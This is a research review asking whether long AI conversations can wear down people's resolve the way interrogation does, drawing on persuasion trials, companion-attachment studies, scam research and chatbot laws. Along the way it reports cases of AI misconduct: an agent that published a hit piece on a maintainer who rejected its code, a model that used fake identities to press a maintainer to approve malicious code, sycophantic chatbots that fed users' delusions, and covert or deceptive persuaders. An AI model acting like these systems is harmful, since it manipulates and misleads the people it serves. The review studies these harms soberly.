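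In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue debts to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. In the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with AI callers, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. In a separate comparison, debts that stayed with AI callers permanently were furthest behind, by 9 percentage points, after about a month.

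This result counts against the idea that a captive audience is all an AI needs. One explanation is that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine. But the lender was still upgrading the AI's basic speech recognition in 2021, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) cites a newer trial in which AI was roughly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to charity. But donors can walk away, so the trial doesn't test how current AI performs when people can't easily leave.

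**Fear of what happens next** can be created without custody. In India, criminals posing as police tell people by phone or video that they are under "digital arrest." BBC's *'You are under digital arrest'* reports that the scam became so serious that Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned about it on the radio, saying that no real agency investigates people this way.

One victim, Ankush Bahuguna, said in a video covered by The Independent that callers kept him on the line for 40 hours and forbade him to contact anyone, with some playing good cop and others bad cop. He believed the police would arrest him and harm anyone he contacted. In a case described in The Federal's *Delhi* (2026), callers kept an elderly couple under "digital arrest" for 17 days. During that time, the wife left the house to visit banks. When a bank manager questioned the unusually large transfers, she repeated the callers'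 cover story instead of asking for help.

These victims could have hung up, but their belief in the threat did much to keep them on the line, which is why the table includes believed custody as well as real custody. The cases don't show how often the scam works, since the many people who presumably hang up don't make the news. The callers were also human, so it is only an inference that an AI with a convincing voice might be able to do the same.

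An AI can also do real harm. El-Sayed and colleagues wrote in 2024 that coercion by AI was still largely hypothetical. In February 2026, after the volunteer software maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published an attack on his reputation that closing a chat window would not have removed. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that he can handle a blog post but finds the precedent frightening.

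### What an AI has that an interrogator lacks

Interrogators get tired, so the police who questioned Ashcraft worked in relays. An AI can continue without relief, and running it for another hour costs very little. Kremidas-Courtney mentions a case in which a person with no history of mental illness spent more than 300 hours talking with a chatbot. That is 25 times the median for interrogations of known length that ended in false confessions, though this person could stop at any time.

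An AI can also be available when someone is weakest. Tired people seem to start with less resistance, and many people talk to AI companions late at night. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her evenings texting her companion until she fell asleep. Nobody kept her awake or isolated her, but she had less contact with people who might have disagreed with the companion. She later ended the relationship with it.

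In principle, an AI can remember everything a person has told it. This could matter because false memories were more common in implantation studies that used personal details. In practice, memory is still one of the weaker features of AI companions. One man in the same interviews stopped confiding in his companion because he had to keep explaining what had happened before. The company may keep a full record of the conversations even if the model can't use it well.

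An interrogator works alone or in a small team, but an AI can appear as many people at once. This might let it imitate the unanimous majority in Asch's conformity experiments or supply a false ally. Some personal agents released in 2026 can also start contact, for example by sending an email. A person who has closed the chat window may still hear from the AI, although they can usually block it or turn it off.

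El-Sayed and colleagues point to two further differences. Over a long interaction, an AI can influence someone in steps too small to notice, and people review hardly any of the vast number of conversations. A disputed confession will usually come before a judge, perhaps with a recording, but if a user gives way to an AI after six weeks, it may be that nobody ever checks how it happened.

These advantages give an AI more opportunities to apply pressure, but none of them makes a single request more persuasive by itself or stops a person who is determined to leave.

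### The maintainer of XZ Utils

People used only email to press Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils, a free compression program used in many versions of Linux. Collin had helped design the .xz file format in the 2000s and was still maintaining the program as an unpaid hobby in 2021. Russ Cox reconstructed the messages in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful improvements to the software. The complaints started the following April, when a "Jigar Kumar" wrote that one of Tan's contributions was taking too long. Collin had already accepted four of Tan's other contributions. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether a related program was still maintained. Collin apologized the same day for being slow, and said his own resources were "too limited," so Tan might have a bigger role in future.

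The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Two weeks later Ens sympathized and suggested in the same message that Collin hand over one of the programs. On June 29 Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already."

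Many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, so the complainers were probably invented to push Collin toward Tan. Tan could make changes directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. In February 2024 Tan added a hidden backdoor, which a developer discovered the next month, 29 months after Tan's first friendly contribution.

Several interrogation pressures appear here without custody. Tan was helpful while the others complained, like a good cop and bad cops. The complainers also seemed to be independent people who agreed with each other. Dark Reading's *Attacker Social-Engineered Backdoor Code Into XZ Utils* quotes the security company Kaspersky, which noted that the identities even talked to one another about replacing Collin. He could have stopped reading the messages, but only by neglecting a project he had looked after for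 years. Sharing control offered him relief from the work and the complaints.

It is less clear that they wore him down. Dark Reading writes that Collin "succumbed to the pressure," and the timeline also concludes that the campaign worked. But Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan in May, before the harshest messages, and the timeline never shows him refusing to share control. It lists only seven messages from the two complainers between April and June, far less than a suspect hears in an hour. Collin and Tan also exchanged private messages that aren't in the timeline.

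Collin needed help, and the person offering it had done months of good work, so accepting was reasonable given what he knew. The attackers may have succeeded mainly by deceiving him about who was helping and who was complaining, with his exhaustion making the offer more welcome. We can't tell how much the complaints added without knowing how many other maintainers received similar messages and kept control of their projects.

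AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which a model used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

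## Do weeks of conversation with an AI change people's opinions?

Someone who talks with an AI every day gives it hundreds of chances to make the same point, so even tiny effects on their opinions could add up if they last. To tell whether weeks of conversation have a larger effect, we first need to know the effect of a single conversation.

### One conversation

The strongest evidence comes from four experiments released in June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Usually, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

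The human experts had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had each held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
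|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

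The advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. The AI did give them reasons, but they had little opportunity to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

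The fourth experiment, the charity trial mentioned earlier, measured what people did. After talking with an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Donating is closer to compliance than giving a rating is, but a pound is very little to give up.

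### People argue less with an AI

People also seem to defend their opinions less when they think they are talking to a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed a question such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some were told that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

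In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance, so they presumably saw little point in arguing with it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more willing to listen to an opposing political message when they thought it came from an AI.

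In the accusation experiment described earlier, a threat prompted students to resist. An AI may provoke less resistance at first, at least on a question like when to exercise, where people have little to defend. It's less clear that resistance would stay low for weeks, because many chatbots back down when challenged, and users who discover this may start arguing.

### Would the effects add up?

Much of the effect of one conversation fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots* (2025), the shift in attitudes from a conversation about immigration fell from 0.363 points on the researchers' scale immediately afterward to 0.206 points after five weeks, so 57% remained.

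Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, still statistically significant, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

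Persuasive effects that fade slowly can build up over repeated conversations. Suppose that 40% of an effect remains after four weeks, that it fades at a steady rate, and that each new conversation adds as much as the first. If someone has one persuasive conversation a week, their opinion would then have shifted about four times as far after the eighth as after the first.

The last assumption is doubtful because the AI may run out of new arguments, and people it has already persuaded can't shift their opinions as much further. If later conversations only renew the effect of the first, eight weeks of them would change opinions little more than one conversation would. We can only find out with an experiment that lasts for weeks.

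### Eight weeks of covert argument

The political scientist Joshua Kalla ran such an experiment. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
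- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

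Judging roughly from the size of the experiment, the 95% margin of error for a simple comparison between two groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations, assuming three equal groups and no dropouts. It might fall to about 0.05 if the analysis adjusted well for people's earlier opinions. With either margin, the true effect of covert argument could easily be zero, but it is very unlikely to be even half as large as the effect of the open conversation.

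Estimating the effect of each covert argument from this result requires knowing how often the topic came up. People who never mentioned the policy received no persuasion, but because assignment was random, they still count in the group's average. If one person in ten had raised it and nobody else's opinion had changed, an average of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 on those who did, about as large as the open conversation's. If half had raised it, the effect on them would be about 0.07. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a biased chatbot would affect a whole population than of how well covert arguments work on the people who encounter them.

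Timing may also exaggerate the contrast. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect was probably still fresh when people gave their final opinions, while the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade. But even if the open conversation's effect shrank to 40%, it would still be about four times as large as the covert one.

Secrecy probably explains little of the difference between open and covert persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by about nine points. The AI did much worse when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. The difference seems more likely to come from how much the AI can argue, since an open conversation has room for dozens of claims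 about one subject, while a covert argument has to fit into an answer to some other question.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is more credible because Kalla also co-wrote *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, which found that a chatbot could change people's minds in one sitting. The conclusion is reasonable for ordinary chatbot use, but it applies less well to people who seek out arguments with an AI or have to deal with one at work.

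### Four weeks on the same topic

The chatbot in Kalla's experiment had to wait for participants to talk to it. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) instead had Italian adults talk to the same AI model once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed one topic throughout, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation, and every conversation had ten exchanges. The final dataset contains 3,080 conversations with 770 people.

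The study made people argue, which they might not have done otherwise. Their first message had to be at least 50 words, and prompts on the screen encouraged them to ask for details, give counterarguments and question the AI's certainty. The AI had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's first message and never let the person change the subject, but it had none to win people over to a particular position. It was therefore closer to a persistent critic than a persuader.

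Before each session, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in language models. Afterwards they rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how far the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

Carrillo and colleagues published Talk2AI as a dataset and did not report how average conviction or trust changed from week to week. They did check that the trust questionnaire measured the same thing in all four weeks, so researchers can compare its scores over time. Researchers can use the data to study gradual change, but there is no finding yet that people's convictions weakened or that their trust grew.

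Such a trend would be hard to attribute to the AI, because everyone talked with one and there is no comparison group to show what four weeks of answering the same questions would do on its own. The ratings can also be hard to interpret. In one sample record, a participant rated their conviction 100, the maximum, and the change in their opinion 50. The AI might have given them better reasons for what they already thought, or they might not have been paying much attention. Their written account of their current views reads like an encyclopedia entry on climate change.

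Dropout is a bigger problem. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 of them passed the quality checks. The people who found the AI most irritating or unsettling may have left early, so the trend among the remaining 29% could be quite different from the trend among everyone who started.

### What the experiments say about resolve

These studies measured how far participants' opinions, which were sometimes weak, moved. In nearly all of them, nobody had refused to do anything. Kalla's covert chatbot didn't penalize refusal, exhaust people or repeat a demand after someone had refused it. The AI models in Talk2AI were more persistent, but they didn't demand anything.

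A study that finds no effect from covert persuasion therefore hasn't tested interrogation-like pressure. Remarks about economic policy during conversations about other things, even if repeated many times over two months, have almost nothing in common with the accusations Peter Reilly faced in custody.

Kalla's result counts against the idea that people gradually absorb a biased source's views just by spending enough time with it. People used a chatbot that took the other side whenever it had the chance, and after eight weeks their average opinion had barely moved. If weeks of conversation do wear people down, they probably do so through something more than contact, such as frequent, direct requests or a relationship the person is afraid to lose. Trials of AI companionship examine attachment, which an opinion survey doesn't measure.

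Opinion surveys can also miss compliance like that of the American airmen who falsely confessed to germ warfare. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on behavior such as signing petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated. A person whose opinion didn't change in eight weeks might still have signed something if the chatbot had asked.

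Resolve may also weaken before an opinion changes. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The AI reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could increase their confidence. Someone who is less sure of a position may find it harder to defend the next time, though they may be less sure because they heard a good objection.

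### Has laboratory persuasion shown up in the world?

Skeptics argue that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, we would have noticed by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) bases this argument mainly on the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Polls in key races had also underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas one would expect them to have overestimated the Democrats if the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign.

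Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, which is much closer to the experiments. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, describes a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, a smaller share than replied to the texts.

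Foreign influence operations provide another test. OpenAI's first report on them covered five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some had the AI write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion," because participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75 once a campaign has paid to reach people, a useful but modest saving on the $100 it costs by traditional methods.

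Some study designs also favor the chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AI models persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did in survey experiments. In one design, the chatbot had up to 500 seconds with each person, while the human advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Both had a captive audience in the experiment, but outside it an advertisement can reach people who would never agree to eight minutes of argument.

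The skeptics' evidence is uneven, however. The failure of an advertisement made with AI is weak evidence about conversation. Elections also depend on too many things for one party's defeat to measure the effect of its advertising methods. The texting figures are complicated too, because campaigns used the technology partly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. And if covert persuasion did succeed, the people persuaded might not know it.

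AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists current uses of AI, including extremist recruitment and false identities that help state-linked workers get hired by Western companies. AISI acknowledges that these examples don't show how effective the influence is. But they suggest that some of the harm is unlikely to show up in election results, because a recruiter may need to persuade only a handful of the thousands of people they contact.

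The low response rates are the skeptics' best evidence, and they fit Kalla's finding that a chatbot has little effect when it can't keep people on its subject. But they come from strangers who received an unexpected political text. Users of a companion app have already chosen to spend hours with it, and many of them would answer if it asked for something.

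## Can weeks of contact with an AI produce dependence and compliance?

Someone who has grown attached to an AI may feel that refusing its requests puts the relationship at risk. For this to wear down resolve, weeks of contact would have to create attachment, and attachment would have to make people agree to things they would otherwise refuse. There is now good experimental evidence that an AI designed to be friendly creates some attachment, but very little evidence about whether attached people give in.

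### Four weeks with a warmer or colder AI

The best evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, December 2025), a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, showed interest in the user and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

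The researchers set the warmth with a *steering vector*. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of those layers to push the model's behavior in a particular direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided doing so. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They could then vary the strength by adding the whole vector (+1), adding half of it (+0.5), leaving the model unchanged (0) or subtracting the whole vector (−1).

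Users can talk a model out of a written instruction to be warm, although writing one would have been simpler than steering the model. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, but the steering was somewhat stronger than any used in the trial.

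The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking AI (a positive dose) with people who used a relationship-avoiding one (a negative dose). The effects are in points on a 100-point scale, except for the health measures.

| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking AI | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth |
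| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 | Fell in all groups |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, mostly in the final week |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | |
| Emotional and social health | None detectable | |

Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* more of it, and in addiction people may want something more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues think a mild version of this began in their trial, because the warm AI became less engaging while people grew sadder about stopping. But sadness increased mostly in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people might have been sadder without having become steadily more attached. The six-point difference between the warm and cold versions is firmer evidence, since the researchers assigned the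 versions at random.

They also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. The four possible combinations cover everyone, so even small changes apparently counted, and random drift in the ratings would have put about a quarter of people in each group. The 23% is therefore not an addiction rate. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more came to want it more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it was one more for every 11.

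A dose of +0.5 had the largest effects. At +1, people liked the AI less and became less attached to it, much as blatant claims of need in companion apps' goodbyes made people want to quit. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of about +0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already closer to the most effective dose than to a neutral one.

Half of the participants had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. This group rated their AI's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group, and saw the AI as slightly more like a friend. But memory had little effect on attachment, wanting or wellbeing. An AI's memory may therefore matter less than expected, although this AI worked from summaries and had not been told to use what it knew to get something from participants.

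The subject of conversation mattered more for reliance. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal subjects scored 8.6 points higher than people assigned to debate British policy. The reliance score partly measured whether people had acted on the AI's advice, which is about as close as the trial came to measuring compliance. But advice about sleep is easier to act on than an argument about rail ownership, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that people's judgment had weakened.

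To see whether repetition matters, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had only one session. A month later, the AI's warmth had no detectable effect on whether they intended to seek AI companionship. This fits the idea that attachment takes repeated contact, but the four-week group answered right after their last conversation, so the difference may partly reflect how recently they had talked to the AI. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

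Kirk and colleagues did include one test of behavior. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times the odds after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session, so Kirk and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe it as "twice as likely". People with a relationship-seeking AI were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye than people with a relationship-avoiding one.

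Conversations with the warm AI improved people's mood right afterward, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional or social health. People who talked about emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about policy.

### What heavy use does and doesn't show

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. For 28 days, 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they chose.

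The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But this is a correlation, because people chose how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

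On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month and socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The randomized comparisons show small effects. People who used voice ended up about 0.1 points less dependent, on a five-point scale, than people who used text. People assigned to discuss personal subjects were slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also slightly less dependent.

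Even these comparisons are hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent. People with the expressive voice talked for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with about 4.4 for people using text. If an appealing voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that part of the harm and makes the voice look safer than it is.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report another result from the same trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In surveys at the start and after the 28 days, the 981 people said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human, both or neither.

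| Assigned subject | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 32% → 43% | 83% → 72% |
| Free choice | 25% → 34% | 81% → 75% |
| Impersonal | 20% → 19% | 83% → 82% |

A month of talking to ChatGPT apparently doesn't draw people toward confiding in it unless some of the talk is personal. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation with heavy use, because the researchers assigned the conversation topics. But before the trial began, 32% of one group chose AI, compared with 20% of another, a larger gap than random assignment would usually produce. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analyzed only 39% of them, so dropouts and exclusions may have unbalanced the groups. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference, which helps but may not fix the problem completely.

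The shift could weaken a person's resolve because friends and relatives can act as allies. Someone who takes a personal problem to an AI instead of a sister may never hear the sister's objection. But people only stated their preferences, and nobody checked whether they confided less in their families.

### A request after a week of friendship

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would do what an AI asked, which neither trial did. The test was part of a study of romance-baiting, a scam in which criminals befriend people online for weeks and then steer them into fake investments.

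For seven days, 22 volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day texting with each of two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI instructed to deny being one. The human partners had six hours of training, and both followed similar plans for building trust, based on real scams but limited to friendship. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the humans 18%. Volunteers also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

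Those percentages represent about ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. Because the same volunteers faced both requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people obeyed both. A standard test gives p = 0.03 if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and p = 0.18 if none of them did. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some people may just have had more use for the productivity app. The difference in trust is better established than this difference in compliance.

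Installing the app was a low-stakes request that took almost no effort. The volunteers received a small payment and had agreed to talk with these partners every day, so they may have seen the request as part of the study. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end. The human partners were amateurs doing this as part of their regular jobs, so the AI's lead doesn't show that it would beat a practiced scammer.

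It's also unclear whether the week of conversation mattered, because nobody asked a comparison group to install the app on the first day. Perhaps 46% would have agreed then too. No participant had refused beforehand, so the study measured compliance but didn't test whether people who had refused would give in.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. The insiders said the trust-building stage lasts weeks or months, and workers then hand the victim to senior staff, who take the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. Since this work is mostly scripted texting, an AI could take over much of it. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said workers used ChatGPT daily, but none described an AI running a whole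 scam. One reason gangs still relied on people was that forced labor was cheaper.

The insiders also said that scammers drop people who keep expressing doubts or rarely answer. This suggests that much of the scam's success comes from finding people who will yield, which takes many conversations but doesn't require wearing down anyone who resists. Cheap AI would help with that search even if it never weakened anyone's resolve.

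### Spirals of agreement

In the most alarming reports about long conversations with AI, people came to believe they had made world-changing discoveries or awakened a conscious machine. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

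At least 70% of the chatbots' messages were *sycophantic*, meaning they flattered the user or agreed too readily. In more than a third, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. In about a fifth, it implied that it had feelings or consciousness. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring it up.

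These 19 people or their families came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. We therefore can't tell from this sample how common such spirals are, or whether chatbots flatter other users as much. An AI labeled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' about 78% of the time.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit at Princeton, avoids the problem of self-selected users by simulating them. One model played a person with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the ordinary chat app, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on a measure of flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice, though GPT-5 still rarely pushed back. The difference shows that companies can reduce sycophancy. But a simulated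 user can't become deluded, so the audit can't measure how the models affect people.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, offer an explanation of how the spirals form. People rate a chatbot's answers during training and tend to prefer those that agree with them, so the chatbot learns to agree. When a user mentions an odd idea, the chatbot endorses it. The user returns and states the idea more confidently and strongly, and the chatbot adapts to the new tone. The researchers call the result an "echo chamber of one" and expect it to be most dangerous for people who are isolated or already have trouble testing their beliefs against reality.

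A warmer manner may make this worse. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector outside the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. An AI that seeks a relationship may therefore be worse at telling users they are wrong.

These spirals probably don't involve lost resolve. Peter Reilly denied killing his mother, and the police pressed him until he stopped. A user who thinks he has discovered faster-than-light travel faces no such pressure from the chatbot, because it agrees with him. If anything, he has too much resolve, and holds on to the idea even when his family and the evidence are against it.

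The cases resemble interrogation in a narrower way. Reilly had nobody to tell him that polygraphs make mistakes, and a user who confides mainly in a chatbot may also hear few objections. Some users may also have doubted an idea until the chatbot talked them out of their doubts. If so, their resistance was worn down. Researchers could settle this by reading chat logs, much as recordings of interrogations can show who first mentioned a detail of the crime. The comparison with interrogation would be much stronger if the chatbot usually introduced the false idea and the user resisted it at first. If the user usually introduced it, the spiral is better described as mutual encouragement.

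### Break reminders and companion laws

OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. California's companion-chatbot law requires a reminder at least every three hours when the operator knows that the user is a minor. The reminder must suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

The two large trials give some reason to think that three hours is too long an interval between reminders. Kirk and colleagues found signs of attachment after conversations of five to ten minutes a day. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and so would normally have stopped long before the first reminder. The reminders could still help people who talk to a chatbot all night, who are probably at greater risk. To test this, a company could randomly assign reminders to some heavy users and compare their sleep, time spent and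 dependence with those of heavy users who got no reminders. Counting how many people close the app right after a reminder would be less useful, because they may come back ten minutes later.

Twelve American states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and to have safeguards for minors and procedures for users in crisis. The crisis procedures address a failure documented in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, where chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of the 69 cases in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

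New York then went further with a new law, which ABC News reported on October 28 in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law bars twelve kinds of chatbot behavior with minors, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). It also protects users whose age the company hasn't checked and carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

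The ban on simulated relationships has more experimental support than the break reminders. Kirk and colleagues reduced attachment by making an AI act less eager for a relationship, and people found the colder version just as helpful. But their participants were all adults, and the effects were modest. A ban on flattery will be harder to enforce, partly because nobody has drawn a clear line between flattery and encouragement. The Princeton audit also found that GPT-4o behaved very differently in the chat app and through the API that software developers use, and that results from one API reversed within two months. A regulator would have to test the app that children use, and do so repeatedly.

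In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many chatbot bills copy measures that already failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose recommends parental controls and narrower safeguards instead, but doesn't test either approach on chatbots.

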